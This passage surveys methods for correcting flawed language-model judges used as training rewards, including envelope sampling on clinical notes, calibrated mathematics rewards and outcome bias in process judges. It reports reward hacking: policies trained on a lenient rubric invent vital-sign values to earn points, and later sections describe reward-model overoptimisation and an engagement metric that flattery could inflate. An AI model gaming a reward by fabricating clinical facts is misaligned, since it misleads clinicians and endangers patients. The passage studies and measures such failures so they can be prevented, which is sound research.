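Labelling the outputs of a policy trained on the flawed judge works if the judge overrates something, but can fail if the judge underrates something, because the trained policy stops producing it. In Yue and Vance's study, for example, the trained students refused to name the capitals of former states, so labels on their answers would rarely have shown that the judge was rejecting correct ones. Labels on the untrained student's answers would have shown this.

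Envelope sampling is meant to handle both kinds of error. The developer does not know the correct reward but assumes that it lies within some distance of the judge's. Training on each reward within that distance would produce a policy. For each possible output, the envelope is the highest probability that any of these policies gives it, and the developer samples outputs for labelling in proportion to this value. An output is then likely to get a label if training on some plausible reward would make it common.

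In practice, the procedure has five steps:

1. Train a copy of the policy on the uncorrected judge.
2. Sample outputs from the copy and calculate how probable each one was.
3. Keep or discard each output at random, with a higher chance of keeping the improbable ones.
4. Have experts label the outputs that remain, and use the labels to correct the judge.
5. Go back to the original policy and train it on the corrected judge.

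To state the guarantee, let j be the judge's reward, h the experts' and r the corrected judge's, and let ρ be the distribution that supplies outputs for labelling. A policy's value J is its average true reward minus the KL penalty, so the best possible policy is π_h, the one trained on h itself. The regret is how far the trained policy falls short of it. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_r) \le \frac{\beta}{2}\; C \;\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(h - r)$$

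The variance measures how much the corrected judge's error varies across the kind of output that received labels. An equal error on every output adds nothing to it, just as an equal error on every attempt cancels out in GRPO. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of how often a policy produces an output to how often ρ selects that output for labelling. The maximum is over all outputs and all policies trained on r, on h or on a weighted average of the two. A large C means training could concentrate on outputs that the labels hardly covered.

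In the example, suppose the correction misses the invented note. The trained policy then writes it 36% of the time, while ordinary sampling selects it 1% of the time, so C is about 36. Envelope sampling brings C down to 2. To see why, write s for the probability that the judge-trained copy gives an output. The envelope's height at that output is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,e^{-\beta\sigma}}, \qquad \sigma = \min\left\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\; S\right\}$$

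M limits the standard deviation of the difference between the judge's reward and any candidate reward, and S limits how much that difference can vary between two outputs. The quantity σ is the most one output's score can rise relative to the rest within these limits. If the limits are just wide enough to include the experts' scores, σ is 0.5 for both notes. Both heights are then almost exactly 1, and the sampler picks each note half the time.

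Sampling in proportion to the envelope gives the smallest possible worst-case C. Let Z be the sum of the envelope's heights over all outputs. For any sampling distribution that covers every output, the ratio of height to sampling probability averages Z, so its largest value is at least Z. Sampling in proportion to the envelope makes the ratio exactly Z for every output.

The guarantee assumes that both h and r are close to j. Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that this "typically cannot be verified". In their clinical experiment the assumption holds automatically, because they set the limits so wide that any rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy them. Limits this wide make the bound useless, though. The sampler aimed to keep 80% of outputs, which by their formulas implies a worst-case C of at least 0.8 × exp(20), nearly 400 million. The support for envelope sampling on clinical notes therefore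 comes from the experiment's results rather than the guarantee.

### Eight labelled notes and a new rubric

The transcripts came from ACI-Bench, a public collection of conversations between doctors and patients. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and the judge was Qwen3-8B with a rubric that awards 0 to 2 points for each of nine parts of a note. The points for vital signs depend only on whether the note documents them, so a note with made-up values can earn the points.

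In one visit, the doctor told the patient that the vital signs looked completely normal but gave no figures. The judge-trained copy of the policy wrote a note listing a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and figures for three other vital signs. The judge gave this note 18 out of 18 points. Terra rated it 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted six invented values, two of them from the blood pressure reading.

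The researchers compared ordinary sampling from the untrained policy with envelope sampling. Each method supplied one note from each of the same eight visits. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the notes and transcripts with the judge's scores and Terra's assessments, and rewrote the judge's rubric. Sol had to justify every substantive change with a disagreement between the judge and Terra in those eight examples. Without that rule, Sol might have added a ban on invented facts regardless of which notes it saw.

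Both samples led to rules against unsupported content, but the penalties differed. In the first of three runs, the rubric based on ordinary notes usually capped a section with a material false claim at 1 point. It gave 0 points to a note with no vital signs, so inventing them could still score higher than leaving them out. The rubric based on envelope notes gave 0 points for any invented set of numbers. The other two runs showed the same difference in severity.

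The researchers then trained the original policy on each corrected judge by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better output in a pair more probable relative to the worse one. The pairs came from a fixed pool of 256 notes written by the original policy. For each of 16 visits, they paired the judge's highest-scored note with its lowest-scored, and the second highest with the second lowest.

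The judge therefore never rewarded notes that the policy wrote during training, whereas with GRPO it would. A policy that keeps producing new outputs for the judge to reward might find errors that neither set of eight notes contained.

### What happened to the trained policies

Each of the three runs had its own labelled notes, rubric and training seed. Each trained policy wrote four notes for each of 16 new visits, or 192 notes per condition, and Terra graded them. The untrained policy wrote 64 notes. The table shows Terra's average quality score and the share of notes with three or more invented numeric vital signs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

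| Training updates | Quality: ordinary labels | Quality: envelope labels | Invented vitals: ordinary labels | Invented vitals: envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0.651 (0.608–0.693) | same policy | 1.6% (0–4.7) | same policy |
| 32 | 0.663 (0.608–0.711) | 0.659 (0.622–0.695) | 0.5% (0–2.1) | 0.5% (0–2.1) |
| 64 | 0.589 (0.547–0.625) | 0.666 (0.628–0.700) | 15.1% (4.7–27.6) | 2.1% (0–6.2) |
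| 128 | 0.563 (0.505–0.623) | 0.658 (0.607–0.702) | 19.8% (4.7–42.2) | 1.0% (0–4.2) |

After 128 updates, the policies trained with envelope labels scored 0.095 higher in quality (interval 0.049 to 0.150). After 32 updates there was no difference, so a short trial run would have made the two rubrics look equally safe.

Envelope labels prevented harm, but they did not clearly make the notes better. The quality score was 0.658, only slightly above the untrained policy's 0.651, and the share of notes with invented vital signs fell from 1.6% (one note in 64) to 1.0% (two in 192). The original judge's completeness score rose from 0.830 to 0.852. With ordinary labels it rose further, to 0.875, while Terra's quality score fell.

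Correcting the judge with eight ordinary labels helped little. In the first run, 15 of 64 notes had three or more invented vital signs when the policy trained on the uncorrected judge, compared with 13 of 64 with ordinary labels and none with envelope labels.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. One of the three runs with ordinary labels produced 26 of the 38 bad notes behind the 19.8% figure, although quality fell below the untrained level in all three. The researchers also repeated training with the first run's two rubrics and two new training seeds. After 64 updates, 10 of 128 notes had three or more invented vital signs with the envelope rubric, compared with 15 of 128 with the ordinary one. The gap is much smaller than in the table, and the envelope rubric's count suggests that it does not reliably keep such notes as rare as 1%.

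An experiment with older models produced a clearer result, though from a single run. The policy was Qwen2.5-14B, and Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the labels, rewrote the rubric and graded 1,600 notes per condition. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs was 0.8% before training, 22.1% after training on the uncorrected judge, 17.4% with ordinary labels and 0.2% with envelope labels. Even with envelope labels, 65% of the notes contained at least one substantive fabrication, compared with 72% before training.

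In both experiments, the same model labelled the notes and graded the final policies, so the results show that a few well-chosen labels can transfer that model's standards to a weaker judge. If the model misses something a physician would object to, neither the correction nor the evaluation would reveal it.

### Labelling the judge-trained policy's notes directly

Envelope sampling takes outputs from a copy of the model trained on the judge's rewards and favours the improbable ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues also tried labelling the copy's notes without favouring improbable ones. After 64 updates, this worked at least as well.

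| Source of the labelled notes | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs, of 192 | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.589 | 29 | 6.7 |
| Judge-trained copy | 0.680 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Envelope sampling | 0.666 | 4 | 4.6 |

The last two rows differ in unsupported claims by more than chance would explain, but their differences in quality and invented vital signs could be due to chance. The two methods picked the same note in 17 of 24 cases, so the benefit in this task came almost entirely from looking at what a policy does after training on the flawed judge.

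The extra step helped in a simulation where the judge overrated four rare bad outputs by different amounts. A judge-trained copy mostly produced the output the judge overrated most, so labels on its outputs corrected that error but not the others. After 64 labels, regret was still above 3.4, compared with about 4.0 without correction. With envelope sampling, it fell below 0.2. Judges with several separate weaknesses may be common in practice, but nobody has yet shown this advantage with a real language model as the policy.

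### A judge that rewards agreement

The researchers' other experiment isolates the choice of labels. A Qwen3.8-27B model answers trivia questions after a user has suggested a wrong answer. It can give only the correct answer or the user's, and because its prompt includes the relevant facts, it is wrong just 3.1% of the time. The judge is the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user. Each label replaces the judge's score for one answer with the true score.

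Because each question had two possible answers, the researchers could calculate the trained policy in closed form from the formula for π_r, with β = 4, instead of actually training one. They averaged the results over 512 random draws of labels on 58 questions.

| Source of the labelled answers | Error after 256 labels | Draws needed to label all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 37.7% | n/a |
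| Untrained policy | 33.5% | more than 14,000 |
| Judge-trained policy | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope sampling | 2.1% | 450 |

The untrained policy almost always answers correctly, so most of the labeled answers drawn from it are ones the judge was not overrating. Envelope sampling picks a wrong answer half the time.

A label in this experiment corrects the score of only one answer, so each of the 58 wrong answers needs its own, and the method takes hundreds of labels. Eight notes were enough to produce a useful clinical rubric because Sol could turn one invented blood pressure into a rule that covers every note. Unlabelled errors do more harm as training optimizes the reward more strongly. With 64 envelope labels, the error was 4.5% at β = 1 but 47.3% at β = 8.

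### Calibration judged on fixed data

Researchers more often choose labels to make a judge agree with people on typical outputs. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a careful version of this approach. To rank chat models, it combines many comparisons by language-model judges with a few by people.

DIAL first separates each judge's position bias from its preferences. Each chat model i has a score $s_i$ with a given judge, and the log-odds that the judge prefers model i's answer to model k's are

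$$s_i - s_k + b$$

when i's answer comes first, and $s_i - s_k - b$ when it comes second. The Swap-Pair reward cancels b by asking about every pair in both orders. DIAL estimates b from all the comparisons together, so it can cope with data in which most pairs appear in only one order.

The next step fits the judges' scores to human preferences. In its simplest form, DIAL assumes that human scores are a rescaled version of the ranking the judges share, so the human labels determine only one number instead of a separate score for each model. For 20 chat models and n human comparisons, this cuts the expected error due to limited labels from about 19/(2n) to 1/(2n). If the judges' shared ranking is wrong, the assumption adds an error that more labels cannot remove, so an adaptive version relies more on the human data when they conflict with that ranking.

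Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with 21 judges, more than 410,000 judgments and real human preferences from three chat benchmarks. When the same side came first in 95% of comparisons, methods that ignored order became less accurate, while DIAL stayed stable. On Chatbot Arena, the largest of the three, fewer than 800 human comparisons were not always enough to compute a ranking on their own, but DIAL still agreed well with the held-out human ranking.

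These are real human labels, which the clinical experiment lacks. But DIAL gives each chat model one overall score, so it cannot correct how a judge scores one rare kind of answer. Cai and colleagues also did not train a policy. They measured success by agreement on held-out comparisons, which an error like the invented vital signs would barely lower, because a judge that makes this error still scores 99% of the notes correctly in the two-note example.

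### Relabelling as the policy changes

Developers can label the policy's outputs again after each round of training instead of predicting how training will change them. In iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), they collect preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retrain a reward model on those preferences, and train the policy again. Each round requires another batch of labels and another training run.

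Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter chat policy in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions from a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of people, and used them to train a separate reward model for the policy. The policy exploited this trained model less in later rounds, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some exploitation remained after the fourth under every design they tried. Training the reward model on labels from all the rounds worked much better than using only the latest.

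Restarting each round from the original policy also worked reliably, whereas policies that kept their earlier training often failed to recover from early exploitation. This supports the last step of envelope sampling, which discards the judge-trained copy. Dandapanthula and colleagues correct the judge only once and leave repeated rounds to future work.

Meta has repeatedly relabelled data with human annotators on a large scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team updated its reward models with new human preferences for each cycle. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement in week-long tests with real users.

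The exception, version 12, looked strongest by one measure. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, its win rate was only 43.7%, and in the live test one of the two engagement measures fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of prompts, as a sign of overfitting. Fresh human labels did not prevent the overfitting, and the team needed a test with users to confirm it. Engagement is also a poor measure of quality, since people may keep talking to a model that flatters them.

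### Labels from clinicians

Clinicians have labelled AI-written notes in other studies, mostly to evaluate judges on fixed data. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), some of them also at Abridge, turned clinicians' written comments on more than 21,000 visits into a checklist of 25 yes-or-no questions for a judge. They tested it on 109 pairs of notes that clinical experts had compared. The notes the experts preferred scored significantly higher on this checklist but not on one that a language model had written without the comments.

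Zhou and colleagues did not train a policy on the checklist. Every question in their published example asks whether a note includes something, such as a follow-up plan or the patient's agreement. A policy trained only on questions like these could earn points by inventing such details, just as it could with the original rubric for vital signs.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compares rubrics that clinicians wrote for individual cases with rubrics that a language model wrote from the same material. A single scoring system applied both kinds to the same notes. The comparison tests whether a model can write rubrics in place of clinicians, but the study again did not train a policy on the rubrics.

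The closest study with both clinicians and a trained policy is *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to recommend diagnoses and treatments for hospital patients. The rewards came from rubrics that a language model wrote for each case. Four physicians revised rubrics, graded answers and compared answers without knowing which model had written them. On the rubric-based test, the model's score rose from 75.3% to 78.0% with GRPO, and to 84.9% after the researchers merged the trained weights with the original ones.

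That test used the same kind of rubric and judge as the training reward, so part of the gain may reflect what the judge tends to score highly. The final model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5, which scored 77.8%. Nagar and colleagues attribute the length to more thorough lists of clinical steps. The physicians' work helped check the rubrics and judges, but the study did not compare ways of choosing which outputs they should label.

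A result from outside medicine also suggests caution about correcting a judge with only a few examples. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed with people much less often outside the 15 code directories its developers had tuned it on. Eight notes are an even smaller sample, and Dandapanthula and colleagues tested their rubrics on 16 visits from the same collection. A hospital with different specialties or note formats would need to check the corrected judge on its own notes, including notes from a policy already trained on the judge's rewards.

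## Turning verdicts into calibrated probabilities: a mathematics reward

In the clinical experiment, a few labels changed the rubric that the judge applied. Labels can also correct the judge's scores directly, so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a policy on scores corrected this way. The policy wrote solutions to mathematics problems, so the experiment involves no agents. The judge graded each solution without seeing the reference answer. Both researchers work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge.

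### What a calibrated score means

A judge is perfectly calibrated if 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other score. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured how far models fall short of this with the expected calibration error. The calculation sorts n answers into M bins by score, compares each bin's average score with the share of its answers that are right, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

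$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average score. Suppose 60 of 100 answers score about 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are right. The other 40 score about 0.3, and 12 of those (30%) are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

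A judge can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If 36% of answers are right, a judge that gives every answer 0.36 has a calibration error of zero, but every attempt in a rollout group gets the same reward, so the policy learns nothing. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore also report the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the judge's score and the truth (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The constant judge would have a Brier score of 0.23, and a judge that was always certain and always right would have 0.

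### What two parameters can correct

The correction is Platt scaling, which leaves the judge alone and adjusts only its output. If p is the judge's probability that an answer is right, the reward is

$$r = \sigma(a \cdot \mathrm{logit}(p) + b)$$

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The fitting procedure picks the values of a and b that make the known labels most probable. An a below 1 makes the judge less certain, and b moves all the scores up or down.

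If a = 0.5 and b = 0, calibration halves the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, which become about 4.4 to 1, or a probability of about 0.81.

Whenever a is positive, r rises with p, so the fit changes the size of rewards but never the order of two answers. If the judge gave 0.95 to a padded wrong answer and 0.90 to a short right one, training would still favour the padded answer after the correction. In this example, the gap between them grows from 0.05 to 0.06. Best-of-N selection would return the same answer with or without the fit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that fits with b = 0, known as temperature scaling, cannot lower a model's accuracy because they preserve the ranking. Preserving the ranking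 also prevents them from raising accuracy.

A correction for length bias needs the length as an input. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimated the average reward of answers of similar length and subtracted it from each answer's reward. This raised the scores of 33 reward models on a static benchmark by an average of 3.11 points. Chat policies trained on the corrected rewards also did better in length-adjusted comparisons. The method assumes that quality is unrelated to length on average, so it under-rewards longer answers where they really are better.

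Changing the size of rewards can change what a policy learns, even if the ranking of answers stays the same. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers one answer with a 99% chance of beating a reference answer and another with a 99.9% chance. With log-odds as the reward and a KL penalty of weight 1, ideal training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten. A transformed reward that levels off at high values keeps the same ranking but multiplies the relative probability by only 1.01. In experiments with chat models, the transformed reward led to less reward hacking.

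The effect also depends on how the training algorithm calculates advantages. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it cancels any correction that only shifts or stretches the rewards in a group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, notes that for this reason two published corrections for known error rates have to be applied after the division.

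Agnihotri and Kapoor used the variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which omits this division. If seven right answers in a group score 0.97 and an eighth scores 0.99, the eighth gets an advantage of 0.0175 instead of 2.47. Small differences between equally good answers therefore stay small, and the size of the judge's scores affects the policy update.

### Two ways to read a probability from the same model

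FuturixAI built its judge, FxAI-DM, from Qwen3.8-27B. It trained the model to choose among listed options by assigning each one a probability, without writing any text. For the reward, the judge chooses whether the final answer is correct or incorrect. The researchers ask about each solution twice, once with the options in each order, and average each option's probability across the two orders. This is meant to reduce the order bias that Swap-Pair addresses for pairs.

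They fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled answers to problems from MATH, a public mathematics dataset. Four other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, had written the answers. The judge and the fit stayed frozen throughout training, so, unlike in the clinical experiment, no labels came from the policy's own outputs.

For comparison, the researchers asked the original Qwen3.8-27B the same question and read the probabilities it assigned to the option letters as its next word. They applied the same order averaging to this ordinary readout and fitted a separate Platt correction to it on the same 1,024 answers. The table shows how each fit changes a score.

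| Score before the fit | Example above (a = 0.5, b = 0) | FxAI-DM (a = 1.036, b = −0.556) | Ordinary readout (a = 0.718, b = −0.799) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

FxAI-DM's scores needed little more than a downward shift, because its *a* is close to 1. The ordinary readout was overconfident, so its fit also had to make extreme scores less extreme.

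Without new labels, FxAI-DM's fit from mathematics also lowered its calibration error on general knowledge, instruction following, graduate-level science and code, while the ordinary readout's fit increased its error on all four. FxAI-DM was still overconfident about code. When its original score was above 0.9, the program was correct only 74% of the time, perhaps because a judge that reads a program without running it can miss the case that makes it fail.

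### Between a coin toss and an answer key

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model than the judge. Each run lasted 100 GRPO steps, with 32 problems per step and eight solutions per problem, and used a very weak KL penalty (0.001). Only the reward differed between runs. One run used the answer key, which shows roughly how much this recipe can achieve when every verdict is reliable. Another gave each solution a reward of 0 or 1 by coin toss, which shows how much accuracy changes when the reward contains no information.

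The researchers then tested each policy on the 500 problems in MATH500, with four solutions per problem. A program compared the final answers with the reference answers, without using the judge.

| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | Gain in points | Average solution length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.2% | n/a | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | +0.65 | 863 |
| Ordinary readout, calibrated | 75.5% | +3.35 | 856 |
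| FxAI-DM, calibrated | 76.8% | +4.65 | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | +4.75 | 1,049 |

FxAI-DM's reward did about as well as the answer key, with a difference of 0.1 points (95% interval from 1.75 points worse to 1.5 points better). It beat the random reward by 4.0 points (interval 2.05 to 6.05). The policy's solutions grew by about a quarter with both FxAI-DM's reward and the answer key, so the growth probably wasn't caused by the judge favouring length. Longer reasoning seems to have helped on these problems, so subtracting a length effect from the reward could have done harm.

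These intervals account for the choice of test problems and the variation between sampled solutions, but not for variation between training runs, because the researchers trained only once with each reward. On two smaller sets of competition problems, 60 in total, the FxAI-DM policy gained 3.3 points, which could be due to chance.

### Why a random reward is a useful control

Training with random rewards can raise a model's accuracy considerably. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an earlier model from the same family. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from random rewards. Without a random-reward control, a researcher could credit a judge with an improvement that almost any reward would have produced, so *Spurious Rewards*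 recommends running one.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far one update can change the policy. They argue that clipping favours habits the model already has. Here the habit was writing solutions as computer code, which was correlated with correct answers.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which models received the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and had to reconstruct the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could do this for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent gain to recall and to the model adapting to the prompt's format.

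Memorised problems cannot explain every gain from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took two versions of an OLMo model, one saved at the end of main pretraining and one slightly later, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs, and the later version gained 4.5. One run took the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%. The effect therefore depends on the starting model and can vary widely between runs.

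Qwen3-1.7B gained only 0.65 points in the random run, so training alone, whatever the reward, is unlikely to explain the improvement. But a single random run gives only a rough estimate of what chance can do. The size of the gains on MATH500 is also uncertain, because *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports signs that Qwen3-8B, a larger model in the same family, memorised test problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor removed training problems that matched test problems, but they could not undo any exposure to test problems during pretraining. All the runs began from the same policy, so comparisons between them are more trustworthy than the size of any one gain.

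### Calibration while the policy changes

Most studies measure a judge's calibration on fixed answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor also recorded whether each of the 25,600 solutions in a training run was correct, without using this information in the reward. They could therefore measure the judge's errors on the outputs that training produced.

| Measured on the policy's own solutions | FxAI-DM | Ordinary readout |
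|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average score minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one | 95.6% | 94.3% |

Both readouts gave scores that were too low on average. For FxAI-DM, the gap between the average score and true accuracy stayed about the same for all 100 steps. If the policy had been exploiting the judge, its scores would probably have climbed above its true accuracy. But 100 steps is a short test, because some of the injected biases in Wang, Hao and colleagues' study took more than 400 steps to cause hacking.

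Much of the calibration error may have had little effect on training, because an equal error on every solution in a group cancels out. Underrating only the right answers does affect training, because it narrows the gap between their scores and those of wrong answers. The ordinary readout underrated right answers about twice as much as FxAI-DM did.

The last row of the table measures ranking, which a Platt fit cannot change, so FxAI-DM's advantage there must come from how FuturixAI trained it. The advantage was clearest in groups with one right answer among eight, where FxAI-DM gave that answer the highest score 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary readout.

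### Overconfidence on hard problems

The untrained policy solved 1,758 of the 5,584 training problems at most three times in eight attempts. When all eight solutions are wrong, an answer key gives them all 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore trained another policy on these hard problems alone, with a reward that gives partial credit. FxAI-DM estimates where the first error occurs, and the share of steps before that point is the solution's progress. The reward is

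$$r + (1 - r) \times 0.5 \times \text{progress}$$

A solution with a 0.2 chance of being right and a first error after 60% of its steps would earn 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.44.

FxAI-DM's estimated error locations were informative. When the policy restarted failed solutions just before the flagged step, it reached the right answer 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it restarted just after. When the step was chosen at random, restarting before or after it made almost no difference.

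After 50 steps, this policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the same hard problems with the answer key. The difference could be due to chance (interval from 2.9 points worse to 0.5 better), but the judge's scores had clearly become less reliable. FxAI-DM gave the solutions an average 0.28 probability of being right, but only 17% were. With partial credit included, right solutions received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the answer key gives 1 and 0.

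A change in how often answers are right could explain much of this overconfidence. In the labelled sample used for the fit, 36% of answers were right. Suppose that right answers and wrong answers each keep the same spread of scores, but only 17% of answers are now right. The odds that an answer with a given score is right are then lower by a factor of

$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.36/0.64} \approx 0.36$$

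and a score of 0.50 should be 0.27. The same reasoning predicts scores that are too low when the policy is right more than 36% of the time. That fits the full training set, where FxAI-DM was underconfident. Even on the hardest level of MATH500, the untrained policy got 44.8% right.

Agnihotri and Kapoor propose repeating the fit with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. On fixed data, refitting with a hundred labels from programming tasks lowered the error on those tasks from 0.142 to 0.090. A new fit would make the scores better calibrated but would not improve the ranking of solutions. On the hard problems, a right answer outscored a wrong one 89% of the time, compared with 95.6% on the full set. Part of that difference is expected, because the full set also compares right answers to easy problems with wrong answers to hard ones, and those are easy to tell apart.

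Using the answer key to reward right solutions and FxAI-DM to give wrong ones partial credit produced the best policy on hard problems, at 75.7%. It scored 0.4 points higher than the policy trained with the answer key alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The missing run without correction

FxAI-DM had about half the ordinary readout's calibration error, but it did not produce a significantly better policy. Its policy led by 1.3 points on MATH500 (interval −0.5 to 3.1). Halfway through training, the ordinary readout's policy led, 74.8% to 73.9%. Retesting the same FxAI-DM policy from that point gave 74.85%, so differences of a point may come from the test itself. Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which readout trains the better policy. They note that in 57% of groups the eight solutions were all right or all wrong, which left few chances for the better ranking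 to help.

Both readouts received order averaging and a Platt fit, so comparing them tests FuturixAI's training of the judge. Even a significant lead would not have shown that calibration works. No policy was trained on uncorrected scores, so the 4.65-point gain shows that the whole judge works as a reward, but not whether the correction contributed.

The correction may have mattered little for FxAI-DM. The fitted correction barely changed high scores, and without order averaging FxAI-DM's accuracy on four static benchmarks fell by at most 0.8 points. The ordinary readout lost 5.4 points on one benchmark and 8.8 on another, so an uncorrected training run with that readout would test the correction better. Even then, the effect on training could be small, because a judge that scores one solution at a time, with the options in a fixed order, may be biased towards "correct" by the same amount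 every time. This would cause errors at a cut-off of 0.5 but would not change which solution scores highest.

Four kinds of run, using each readout with and without the correction, would separate these effects. A further run with order averaging but no Platt fit would show what the two fitted parameters add. The researchers say they need three runs per reward to settle the differences they found, and a subtle effect might need more. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker of mathematics answers that was far more accurate than a standard one on fixed data but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. The tests should also include a policy from outside the Qwen family, since 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model.

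## Hiding the test result from a judge of coding agents

A process judge is meant to grade how an agent worked, but if it sees whether the agent succeeded, it may grade the result instead. The obvious remedy is to hide the result. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* by showing a judge the same trajectories with and without the test result. They used fixed trajectories and did not train a policy on the scores. The experiment is useful here mainly for showing what a process score reflects before a developer adds it to a reward.

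### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision more highly because it turned out well. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation for a man with chest pain, although 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, even though the physician had the same information both times. Seven of the eight students who were later asked whether outcomes should count said no, but those seven had also rated the successful decisions higher. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication of the effect with 692 participants.

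Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know what happened to overestimate how probable it was beforehand. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some people how a situation had ended and asked how likely that ending would have seemed beforehand. They gave higher probabilities than people who did not know the ending. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones.

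Baron and Hershey separated outcome bias from hindsight bias by telling their students the risk. The students could not overestimate the 8% chance of death, but they still rated the decision lower when the patient died. If an agent restarts a server at a quiet hour and the restart happens to corrupt a file, a judge with hindsight bias thinks the agent should have foreseen the problem. A judge with outcome bias may give the step a low grade even if it agrees that the risk was tiny.

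Language models may not share the human hindsight bias. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely an everyday event was, either without telling them the outcome or after telling them that the event had happened and instructing them to set that aside. In all four configurations that entered the formal test, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models gave lower estimates when they knew the event had happened, whereas people tend to give higher ones. Jhang does not identify the cause.

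There is better evidence that chance outcomes affect how models assess a decision. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models the record of an agent that had used the more reliable of two tools and failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, along with the full reliability log, and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. The effect was clear in six of the models and small or absent in the other five. A lucky success with the less reliable tool had almost no such effect.

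Some of this may have been sensible caution, because a recent failure could be a sign of a broken tool when the log didn't include a statement that failures were independent. The effect was about four times as large without that statement.

### Why a process judge may grade luck

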